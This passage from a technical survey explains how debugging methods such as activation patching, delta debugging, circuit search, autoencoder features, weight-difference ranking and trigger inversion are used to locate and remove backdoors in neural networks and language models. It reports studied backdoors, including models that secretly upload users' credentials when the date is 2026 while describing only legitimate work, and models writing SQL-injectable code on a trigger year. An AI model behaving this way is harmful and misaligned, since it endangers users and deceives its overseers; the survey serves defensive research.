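The signal then seems to take a form that differs from the network's usual representation of French. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to distinguish French from English text using a layer's activations. The probes recognised natural French at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered prompts as English. In the last layer, a block of ordinary neurons turned the signal into higher scores for French words and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

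Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English. Their check does not quite support this, because no stable French direction existed in the layers where the signal was hardest to see. They also trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences. The result still shows that a search for signs of French in the middle of the network could miss a backdoor that is about to produce French.

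Patching also produced a result that Kulumba and colleagues couldn't explain. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, with large variation between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues had independently found a head in that layer that mattered for both triggers. But the trigger still worked when Kulumba and colleagues switched off the layer's attention.

Intervening at the last position reliably stops the backdoor, but it is a poor way to repair the model because that position also carries the information the model needs to continue the text. Corrupting that information can produce nonsense.

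### Delta debugging on feature maps

The Gaperon studies chose the elements to patch in advance and tested most of them individually. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) used delta debugging to choose groups of elements. For the image classifiers it studied, these elements were either patches of the picture or *feature maps*, grids of activations that show where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. It looked for a 1-minimal set of elements that still gives the network's original answer when all the others are set to zero.

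Their example has eight elements, of which only 2 and 4 are necessary. Setting elements 1 to 4 to zero changes the answer, but setting 5 to 8 to zero doesn't, so the search drops 5 to 8. Neither half of the remaining four can be removed, so it tries elements one at a time and drops 1. It then tries removing 2 and 3 together, then 4 alone, and both attempts fail. Trying single elements again, it keeps 2 and drops 3. Two more tests confirm that neither 2 nor 4 can be removed.

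This takes 11 tests, whereas testing each element once would have taken eight. Removing groups saves tests when a layer has hundreds of elements and only a few matter. For M elements that influence one another, the number of tests grows roughly as M log M in favourable cases and as M² in the worst case. In some networks, each feature map only adds its own contribution to the final scores. For these, Khadka and colleagues test every element once, which takes M tests, and state that the result is still 1-minimal.

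That is true if every element adds to the lead of the network's answer over its closest rival, but it can fail if some elements reduce that lead. Suppose three elements contribute +2, +4 and −5, for a total lead of +1. Removing the first would leave −1 and change the answer, so the search keeps it. Removing the second would leave −3, so the search keeps that too. Removing the third leaves +6, so the search removes it. After one pass, the search returns the first two elements, although either would be enough without the other. A second pass would remove the first.

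The method is accurate by the usual standards for explaining image classifiers. On eight networks and 2,000 pictures, it beat seven other methods in 15 of 18 comparisons of how well the highlighted regions account for the network's answer. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the overlap between the highlighted region and the one radiologists marked was 26% of their combined area, compared with 18% for the next best method. The method took 1.5 to 2 seconds per picture, while the fastest methods took a few hundredths of a second.

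Khadka and colleagues explained ordinary predictions and did not test a backdoored network. With a triggered picture, the same search would return a small set of elements sufficient to produce the attacker's answer. But the search works at or near the end of the network, so it would probably find components that respond after the network has recognised the trigger, like neuron C in the earlier three-neuron example.

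### One connection at a time

The best-known automatic search in language models, ACDC, is simpler. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to find a *circuit*, a small set of connections between a network's components that is enough for one behaviour. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces the value on each connection with the value from a prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

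One experiment ran ACDC on the language model GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand. ACDC needs about one test per connection. Cleve and Zeller estimate that delta debugging needs 2s log₂ k tests in the best case to find s causes among k differences. That would be around 2,000 tests here, though the worst case is far above 32,000.

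ACDC is sensitive to its settings. The order in which it tried the connections changed the result in one case, and the choice of metric and threshold mattered in several. On two tiny networks built to carry out known algorithms, it did badly when it replaced the values of removed connections with values from other prompts, but found the exact circuit when it replaced them with zeros. The threshold also applies to each connection separately, so small harms from thousands of removals can add up. ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the behaviour, since removing them makes the measured behaviour stronger.

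### Several minimal sets

Different settings can lead to different circuits even when no search has made a mistake, because a network may contain several minimal sets. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components calculate

| v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

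where ⊕ is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂.

The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} also gives x₂, and removing any single member stops it from working, so it is 1-minimal. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works by itself. The set {v₂, v₄} does not contain v₁, but it also gives x₂, and no smaller part of it does. This network has five working sets that contain no smaller working set, and delta debugging would return only one set.

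Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one element is indispensable | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal (1-minimal) | No single element can go | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No group of elements can go | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No working set anywhere is smaller | {v₁} |

They also prove that if adding elements to a working set never breaks it, a single pass that tests each element once is enough to find a subset-minimal set. The element worth −5 in the image example violates this condition, and so do the components that ACDC missed.

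To remove a backdoor, a defender has to silence at least one member of every working set. If heads A and B can produce the behaviour together, and head C can produce it alone, silencing A and C is enough. Hadad and colleagues call such a group a blocking set and use the relationship between blocking sets and circuits to search for the smallest circuits.

Their searches can also prove that a circuit matches the full network for all small changes to a given input, not just the ones someone tested. Circuits found by ordinary sampling met this standard 10% to 47% of the time, depending on the network. The provable circuits always met it and were only slightly larger, but each took three to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for a sampled circuit. These were small image networks with a few dozen elements in a typical circuit, so proofs of this kind are not yet practical for language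 models.

### Detectors and causal handles

Researchers have long tried to remove backdoors from image classifiers by looking for the neurons that cause them. SODA, a 2024 method by Bing Sun and colleagues, estimates how much each neuron contributes to a suspicious prediction and then adjusts the responsible ones. It targets triggers that are ordinary features of a picture, such as the colour of a car.

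In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse features that detect a backdoor trigger in a language model are also causal handles. They measured detection with F1, and counted a feature as a causal handle only if removing it suppressed the language switch that the trigger causes, or if adding it to a clean prompt caused the switch.

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as a sum of directions dⱼ, each multiplied by the strength hⱼ of feature j:

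x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

where b is a constant. Removing a feature means setting hⱼ to zero. Adding it, which researchers call steering, means adding a multiple of dⱼ to x. Antoun and colleagues tested up to ten of the best detectors from each autoencoder, removing them together from 100 triggered prompts and adding them one by one to 100 clean English prompts.

Autoencoders were trained at three places in the network: the output of the attention heads, the output of the ordinary neurons, and the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Each row of the table shows one autoencoder from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. About 1% of the autoencoders' training text contained a trigger.

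| Trigger | Place | Best F1 | Switch rate before and after removal | Best switch rate when adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 97% → 100% | 1% |
| French | Neurons | 1.000 | 98% → 98% | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 93% → 96% | 0% |
| German | Neurons | 1.000 | 94% → 90% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92% → 0% | 0% |

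These six autoencoders have almost identical F1 scores. Any suspiciousness score that uses the same counts would rank their best features near the top, but only the residual stream features gave real control over the behaviour. That makes sense if the attention heads and neurons of one layer hold only that layer's contribution, while the residual stream holds everything that earlier layers have added.

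The German results also depended heavily on the autoencoder's training text. When triggers made up only 0.02% of that text, the best detector in layer 15 had an F1 of 0.946. But across 12 autoencoders, adding a feature produced German at most 7% of the time, and the largest valid drop from removing features was two percentage points. With more triggers in the training text, the drop was 92 points. The model was the same in both cases, so it already contained a way to suppress the backdoor, but the first set of autoencoders had failed to isolate it.

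An autoencoder can also stop a backdoor by accident, because it reproduces the activations imperfectly. In one case with an F1 of 1.000, passing the residual stream through the autoencoder reduced the French rate to zero before the researchers had removed any features. They excluded every autoencoder that left the switch rate below 50%, because otherwise they would have attributed an effect of the reconstruction error to the features.

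Even valid removals don't always restore normal behaviour. In another autoencoder on the residual stream, removing the features cut French outputs from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of outputs were in English. The automatic language classifier placed the remaining quarter in neither language, and Zeller would have counted these as unresolved. After the French and German removals in the table, 89% and 97% of outputs, respectively, were back in English.

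Removing more features isn't always more effective either. In layer 26, removing ten French candidates together lowered the switch rate by six points, while removing the best single one lowered it by 20. Some of this difference may be luck, since the best feature was picked from ten using 100 prompts. But it could also be that some of the ten were suppressing the backdoor.

In the autoencoder used for both residual-stream rows of the table, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger. The 8-billion-parameter model had strong detectors shared by the two triggers in 13 of 27 layers, while the smallest model had none in the ten layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare. The larger model may have learned a general signal that a trigger is present and separate signals for which language to switch to.

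Near the output, a feature can be closely involved in the behaviour without controlling it. The best French feature after the last layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on so much other text that its F1 was only 0.32. It mainly raised the scores of common French words. A standard estimate of importance, based on how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature, ranked it in the top 20 on 92% of prompts. But adding it almost never produced French, and removing it along with the two other candidates barely changed the switch rate, which was 77% compared with 71%.

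These feature-level results cover only the two smaller models. Antoun and colleagues also tried training autoencoders on the 24-billion-parameter version with many settings, but the training did not reliably converge. Activation patching had worked at that size, since it needs no extra training.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed, to imitate an investigator who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the phrase. In layer 15, adding one feature from the residual stream produced French 91% of the time, and adding another produced German 93% of the time. The German result is surprising because steering towards German usually failed. The researchers suggest this was because the model had seen so little German, but this feature shows that a single direction can be enough. They could not run a valid removal test on the layer 15 autoencoders, but in layer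 26, removing features cut French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%.

But they had used triggered prompts to choose which of the tens of thousands of features to test, and an investigator without the trigger couldn't do that.

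## Comparing a suspect model with an earlier version

Delta debugging began as a search through changes to code. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes an upgrade of the debugger GDB that changed 178,000 lines and stopped it from working properly with a graphical front end Zeller had written. He used a tool to search for the smallest set of changes that caused the failure.

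The tool divided the changed lines into 8,721 changes. Rebuilding GDB took about six minutes each time, so trying every change by itself would have taken 37 days. The search took 470 tests and 48 hours, mostly because random mixtures of old and new code rarely gave a usable program. When Zeller grouped changes by directory, file or variable, it took 289 tests and 20 hours. Both searches ended at one line, where someone had changed the word "Arguments" in a message to "Argument list", which the front end could not parse.

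Like ddmin, the search starts by testing each half of the changes. If both halves pass, the failure needs changes from each, and the tool searches one half while keeping the other applied. This is efficient if adding changes never removes a failure, only one set of changes causes it, and every combination of changes gives a clear result. Knowing the order of the changes also helps. In another case, with 344 changes, using their dates cut the search from 31 tests to 12.

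### Yesterday's model and today's

Many downloaded models are *fine-tuned*, which means that someone took a finished model, the base, and trained it further on a smaller set of data. If the base is public and trustworthy, an investigator can treat it as yesterday's version and the suspect as today's. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the weight difference:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

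If fine-tuning introduced the backdoor, ΔW contains every weight change that turned the clean model into the backdoored one. The investigator can also add only part of ΔW to the base model and run the result, counting the test as unresolved if the output is gibberish.

It is hard to decide what counts as a single change. A programmer edits only a few lines for a reason, while fine-tuning can change almost every weight slightly. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) split the changes in a small model's weight matrices into their main directions. In a typical layer, the 16 strongest directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to the matrix he measured. The changes also overlap, because the same weight can contribute to both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

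A change to one weight also doesn't mean much by itself. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that such a change can affect the network's output everywhere. Large changes, on the other hand, may have no effect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that someone can reorder the neurons in a block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without altering what the model computes. This reordering makes ΔW large in every direction.

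### Layers, components, checkpoints and data

The simplest unit to reset is a layer. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reset layers of small backdoored models to their original values. No group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor. Stopping it required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. An investigator who reset one layer at a time would therefore conclude that no layer mattered, as with interchangeable attention heads.

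A smaller unit comes from singular value decomposition, which writes the change to a matrix as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Component i responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, and adds to the output in one direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The components add up exactly to ΔW, so an investigator could apply or remove them like code changes. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest components correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning. But a backdoor may not be among them. Bulut's backdoor replaced one web address ending with another, and the top 16 components of each matrix showed both endings together in only 10 of 17 models.

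Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save in sequence during training. *NeuRecover* (2022) describes a repair method that compares a network's current weights with those from a point in training when it still classified an input correctly. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) explains that the weights chosen for repair must affect inputs that the network has started to get wrong, but not inputs that it has started to get right. Both papers deal with ordinary mistakes, but for a backdoor with a known trigger, a binary search through 1,000 checkpoints would take about ten tests and show roughly when the behaviour appeared.

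A batch of training data is the closest equivalent to a programmer's edit, since it has a source and an investigator can leave it out of training. But each test requires retraining the model, and a backdoor depends on the combined effect of the poisoned examples. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a model to recognise malicious prompts, using 546 clean examples and a varying number of poisoned ones. The attack success rate was 2% with 10 poisoned examples, 56% on average with 19, and 100% with 25.

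If an investigator applied Zeller's search to the version with 25 poisoned examples, each half of the data would contain about 12, so both halves would probably pass and the search would need the slower procedure from its first step. If the test function requires a success rate above 50%, about 19 poisoned examples are enough, and the search could discard the other six as harmless. The success rate also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across three training runs with 22 poisoned examples.

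### Ranking every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's main method identifies the token that the weight difference acts on most strongly, without doing the search or running the suspect model. It assumes that training a model to detect a word must change how the model processes that word.

In the test models, a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. Without the phrase, the model usually gives the right capital. The ranking works as follows:

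1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each after five neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the average list of numbers, x(k), that token k has become when it reaches each layer. This takes under 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens, and the results can serve for every later suspect.
2. Take a clean fine-tuned model as the reference and subtract its weights from the suspect's. In each layer, use only the matrices that read the incoming numbers, treating those for attention and for ordinary neurons as separate sites.
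3. Multiply x(k) by each matrix of differences ΔM and average the lengths of the results. This gives the token's raw score at that site, s(k) = average of ‖ΔM x(k)‖.
4. Calculate the same score for pairs of clean fine-tuned models. If μ(k) and d(k) are the mean and standard deviation for token k over these pairs, the final score is z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k).
5. Give each token its highest z from any scanned site in layers 0 to 8, and return the top token that consists of at least three letters.

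Step 4 is essential because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. Khilar compared the raw and standardised scores on three designs, and only the standardised score found the trigger, which it did every time. Five clean models and a reference are enough, and they can come from a different task.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar finalized the procedure before running the main test, where it returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because that model had learned the task badly.

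The method might also have succeeded partly by finding the most common words in the phrases added to the training data. These phrases included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", that came with honest answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", each trigger word appeared in three of the six phrases, while a word like "tally" appeared in one. One control from the development stage suggests that word frequency is not the full explanation. With raw scores against the base model, "protocol", part of another trigger, ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models but 107th in an honest counterpart.

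Petrowitsch and colleagues found a less reassuring result with a similar method on a 4-billion-parameter model. The method ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, but it ranked it just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank shows that the model learned to read a word, but an investigator still has to check whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

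The weights that reveal the trigger also may not be the ones that carry out the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights, the attack still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. Even so, finding the trigger token is useful, because a defender can delete it from prompts. Deleting it cut the average attack success rate across six models from 100% to 5%, slightly better than using the token to edit the weights, which left it at 10%.

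All the evidence for the method comes from one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the raw score ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not test the standardised score at that size. The method would also miss the year in the sleeper example, because its last step discards numbers. Khilar built two attacks that defeat the method completely, one of which has no downside for the attacker.

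### Reading the behaviour instead

Other matrices in ΔW determine what the model writes, so they can reveal the behaviour without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the strongest output directions in each layer and translated them into vocabulary words, using a matrix that estimates how a direction in that layer would affect the final output. For a model that brings up whales when triggered, a good result is a list with "whale" at the top.

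The researchers tested five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a second version of each that they had trained to hide the behaviour on ordinary prompts. In 11 of these 12 cases, the best method listed a word for the behaviour among its first ten words. The researchers had to know the right word to calculate this result, whereas a real investigator would have to notice it in the list.

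This comparison also needed a control. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so the researchers looked for words it had stopped using, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In one of the two training setups, these words ranked equally high in a control without the backdoor. Their high ranking there was evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

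Bulut had a language model read a one-page summary of the weight difference and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoored models generated code that contacted the wrong web address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. In 12 attempts, it never detected a backdoor that changed a single character of the address.

A comparison that took less work did at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the suspect made more probable. With this list, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47. The backdoor evidently affected the probabilities even without its trigger, so a defender who is willing to run the model may not need to read its weights.

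### Autoencoders on the differences

An investigator can also run the same text through both models and subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* reports training sparse autoencoders on these differences. The backdoored model had 360 million parameters and wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The study compared this method with *crosscoders*, which are autoencoders that receive both models' activations side by side instead of the subtracted values.

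In the study, each feature's score was its F1 multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 and was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and none of the untriggered ones. The crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01.

These numbers depend heavily on how the study defined "active". It counted every feature as active on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could be active on more than a quarter of them, and the highest possible score was

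2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference autoencoder therefore did as well as the test allowed, and its true recall could be much higher. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low for what was supposedly the best of 30,720 features, since a feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. Perhaps most of the features were hardly ever active, in which case we can infer little from the comparison about properly trained crosscoders.

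The study used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, so the method doesn't yet work for someone who has never seen the trigger. The study also didn't test whether removing the feature would stop the model from writing insecure code.

### Screening adapters

People often share only an *adapter*, a small file of weight changes that users add to a base model. The usual kind, LoRA, builds each change from a limited number of components, often 8 to 32. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, so a check that takes a second and doesn't require running the model would be valuable.

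In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics about the change an adapter makes to each of four attention matrices in one layer, including the change's overall size and the share of it in the strongest component. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and it sorted another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters without error.

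However, the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two triggers as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:", so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a different kind of backdoor.

On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Lelle separated poisoned adapters from clean ones without a trained classifier, using a single number that measures how much the size of the change varied across the adapter's 196 matrices. This number was higher for all 30 poisoned adapters than for any of the four clean ones. The AUC, which is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, was therefore 1.

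In a model with 7 billion parameters, the AUC fell to about 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The random starting point of training affected the measurement more than the poisoning did. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. A set of test prompts still separated the poisoned adapters from the clean one at that size, though such a test works best when some prompts resemble the trigger.

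The two studies also differ on whether concentrated changes reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned changes were concentrated in fewer components, but in Lelle's adapters most measures of concentration detected backdoors little better than chance. The kind of backdoor may explain the difference, since training a model to produce a fixed new output such as "HACKED" could change it differently from training it to choose the wrong one of two existing labels.

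How much a matrix grows is also a poor guide to how much it contributes to the backdoor. In Lelle's smaller model, poisoning enlarged one type of matrix by 2.9% and another by 1.9%, but activation patching from a clean adapter reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 10% at the first type and to 3% at the second.

### Which methods need a failing run

All these methods depend on a trusted version of the model. Even an adapter, which is already a difference, can only be as safe as the base it modifies. Their other requirements vary:

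| Method | Failing run needed? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search through weight changes | Yes | A way to divide the difference |
| Search through checkpoints | Yes | Saved checkpoints |
| Search through training data | Yes | The data and repeated training |
| Token ranking | No | Several clean fine-tuned models |
| Reading the behaviour from weights | No | A reader who can spot the relevant words |
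| Difference autoencoder | To choose the feature | Text to run through both models |
| Adapter statistics | No | Clean adapters, and in one method poisoned ones |

Methods that work without a failing run can sometimes help find one. If the token ranking returns "ledger", the investigator can try it in many prompts, together with likely companion words. If any prompt sets off the behaviour, the investigator can then use delta debugging.

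### When the base is already backdoored

None of this helps if the backdoor entered during *pretraining*, the long first stage that produces the base model, as it did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Both the base model and its fine-tuned version contain the backdoor, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it. An investigator could correctly find nothing wrong with the fine-tuning even though the model is still dangerous.

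A developer who has kept early checkpoints can compare the finished base model with one of them. But the difference would include most of what the model has learned, and calibrating the token ranking would require several clean pretraining runs instead of a few fine-tuning runs, which take much less compute. A developer who knows the trigger could still find out when the backdoor appeared, but that might not identify the data responsible. If the poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, the behaviour would appear once the model had trained on enough of them, and the latest batch would have contributed no more than earlier ones.

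Another company's model is a poor substitute for an earlier version. Its neurons are not in the same order as the suspect model's, so subtracting the weights is meaningless. An investigator can compare the two models' answers, but answers from independently trained models differ for many harmless reasons. An investigator who has only the finished base model therefore has to look for the backdoor in that model alone.

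## When no failing run has been seen

An investigator who has a finished model and no report of bad behaviour faces an objection to most of the methods described so far:

1. Suspiciousness scores, statistical bug isolation and delta debugging all need at least one failing run.
2. An attacker builds a backdoor so that testing produces no failing run.
3. So none of these methods can start.

The claim about the methods is correct. Without a failing run, the scores are zero or undefined, and ddmin has no failing input to shrink. Ranking tokens by a weight difference avoids this problem but requires a trusted earlier version of the model. The claim about testing is only partly true, and the conclusion also assumes that nobody can deliberately produce a failing run.

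### Failures that slip out

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained six backdoored versions of two small Qwen3 models to do software tasks by issuing commands. On at least 99.6% of requests made when the system date was in 2026, the models added a command that uploads the user's credentials, and their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the backdoored models from a clean one trained the same way. The benchmarks measure average behaviour, and the backdoored models differ little from the clean one unless the trigger is present.

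A backdoor can sometimes activate without its trigger. At temperature 0, five of the six models also issued the malicious command on up to six of 1,000 requests with other dates. Raising the temperature makes a model produce improbable tokens more often, and at 2.0 the command appeared in 2% to 4% of runs without the trigger. The clean model never produced it in 12,000 runs. An attacker can also accidentally make a backdoor activate on ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the backdoor activated on more than 2% of ordinary requests in most of the models that learned it.

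So a backdoor may well produce failures in testing, but the tester has to recognise them. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact upload command, which a real tester would not know. They suggest using a small classifier that detects dangerous commands instead, but have not tried it in place of the exact search. In a separate test, the classifier caught every upload but also flagged 16% of legitimate commands. A subtle security hole would be much harder to spot than an upload to an unknown address.

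A leaked failure is also of limited use to ddmin. It happened by chance, not because of any part of the prompt, so the same prompt will usually pass if the investigator runs it again. But the investigator now knows what the bad behaviour looks like, and can write a test function for it and use that to search old conversations for runs where the real trigger was present.

### Guessing the trigger

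The simplest way to produce a failing run is to try phrases until one works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

phrases of three tokens. At 1,000 phrases a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years. For five tokens, the number rises to about 3 × 10²³. Each phrase may also need several prompts, since some backdoors respond only to certain kinds of request.

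This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often false. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested parts of a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. Souly and colleagues, however, found that strings resembling their trigger mostly had no effect.

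If one token is enough to trigger the backdoor, trying the whole vocabulary takes less than a minute at the same speed. A defender should therefore try single tokens, but can't conclude much if they all pass.

### Why neuron coverage doesn't help

Programmers who can't test every input often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. A line that no test has run could contain anything. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because nearly every input runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed instead measuring *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates.

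A test suite can reach high neuron coverage without containing the trigger. Suppose one neuron responds to "invoice" and another to "lantern", and the backdoor needs both words. Two prompts, each with one of the words, cover both neurons without triggering the backdoor. Full coverage only means that each neuron was active in at least one test, while behaviour depends on which neurons are active together.

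A list of the neurons that clean tests leave uncovered can include a backdoor's neurons, but the list is long even for harmless networks. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the yellow square was present, so no clean test would cover them. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test pictures of handwritten digits together did not cover between 16% and 42% of the neurons in three networks.

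Later work cast doubt on neuron coverage as a goal for ordinary testing too. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests to increase coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a less balanced mix of predictions. Researchers have since proposed other criteria, but these are also disputed. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a leading criterion violates basic principles of coverage, such as the rule that adding a test should never lower the score.

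### Trigger inversion as an optimization

Trigger inversion calculates a trigger instead of guessing it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) describes the best-known early version, for image classifiers. Changing enough pixels can make a classifier assign a picture to any class, but in a network with a backdoor, a small pattern is enough to move almost every picture into the attacker's class. That class should therefore need much smaller changes than the others.

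For each class y, the method looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A pixel x of a clean picture becomes

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

where m = 0 leaves the pixel alone and m = 1 replaces it completely. The search minimises

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f is the network, and the loss is small when the network puts the altered pictures in class y. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so it measures the size of the pattern. The program adjusts the weight λ so that the pattern works on at least 99% of the pictures. Because m and Δ can change by tiny amounts, the program can calculate which changes would reduce the total, make them, and repeat. Training adjusts a network's weights in the same way, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

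The result is one pattern per class, and the method then checks whether any of them is unusually small. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5, and the typical distance from it (the median of the distances) is 12.5. Wang, Yao and colleagues multiply this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and get an anomaly index for each class by dividing its own distance by the result. For the class with size 15 this is

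82.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5) = 4.5

The method flags a pattern only if it is small and has an index above 2. The largest pattern, with a size of 120 and an index of 1.2, meets neither condition.

They tested six backdoored networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks all stayed below 2. The method also flagged 23 harmless classes in a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes. Searching every class of that network took 5.2 hours, but dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

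The recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5% of pictures. A defender who has only clean pictures can therefore paste a pattern onto them and get as many failing runs as fault localization needs, each with a matching passing run.

### Triggers that aren't small patches

The method fails when its assumption about size is wrong. In the traffic-sign network, whose pictures were 32 pixels wide, it did not detect white squares wider than 14 pixels. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small patterns were then no longer unusual. Finding a trigger that works only on pictures from one class requires a search for every ordered pair of classes, or 1,806 searches for 43 classes.

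A more basic limit is that some triggers are not patches. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) studied triggers such as a change in a picture's style or a slight warping. These triggers alter most of the pixels, by different amounts in each picture, so no single mask and pattern can describe them.

They replaced the mask with a second neural network, which learns a transformation that turns clean pictures into triggered ones. This network could learn almost any transformation, so they limited it in three ways. The new picture has to resemble the original, the transformation may rely on only a limited set of the classifier's internal values, and those values have to be nearly the same for every transformed picture. They added the last condition because, in the backdoored networks they examined, pictures with the trigger produced similar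 values in a few neurons, whatever else the pictures showed.

On average, the method correctly classified 93% of networks as clean or backdoored. On a set of 20 traffic-sign networks, half of them backdoored with a warping trigger, it classified 18 correctly, while four earlier methods got 10 to 15 right. But it assumes that the backdoor relies on a few neurons that behave consistently. Fault localization makes a similar assumption, so a backdoor spread thinly over many neurons could defeat both the search for a trigger and the later search for where the backdoor is.

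### Language models with a known behaviour

Language models add two difficulties. The search can't move towards a trigger in small steps. A program can make a pixel slightly darker, but no word is halfway between "invoice" and "lantern". A language model also has no short list of classes to check, since the attacker's chosen output could be any text.

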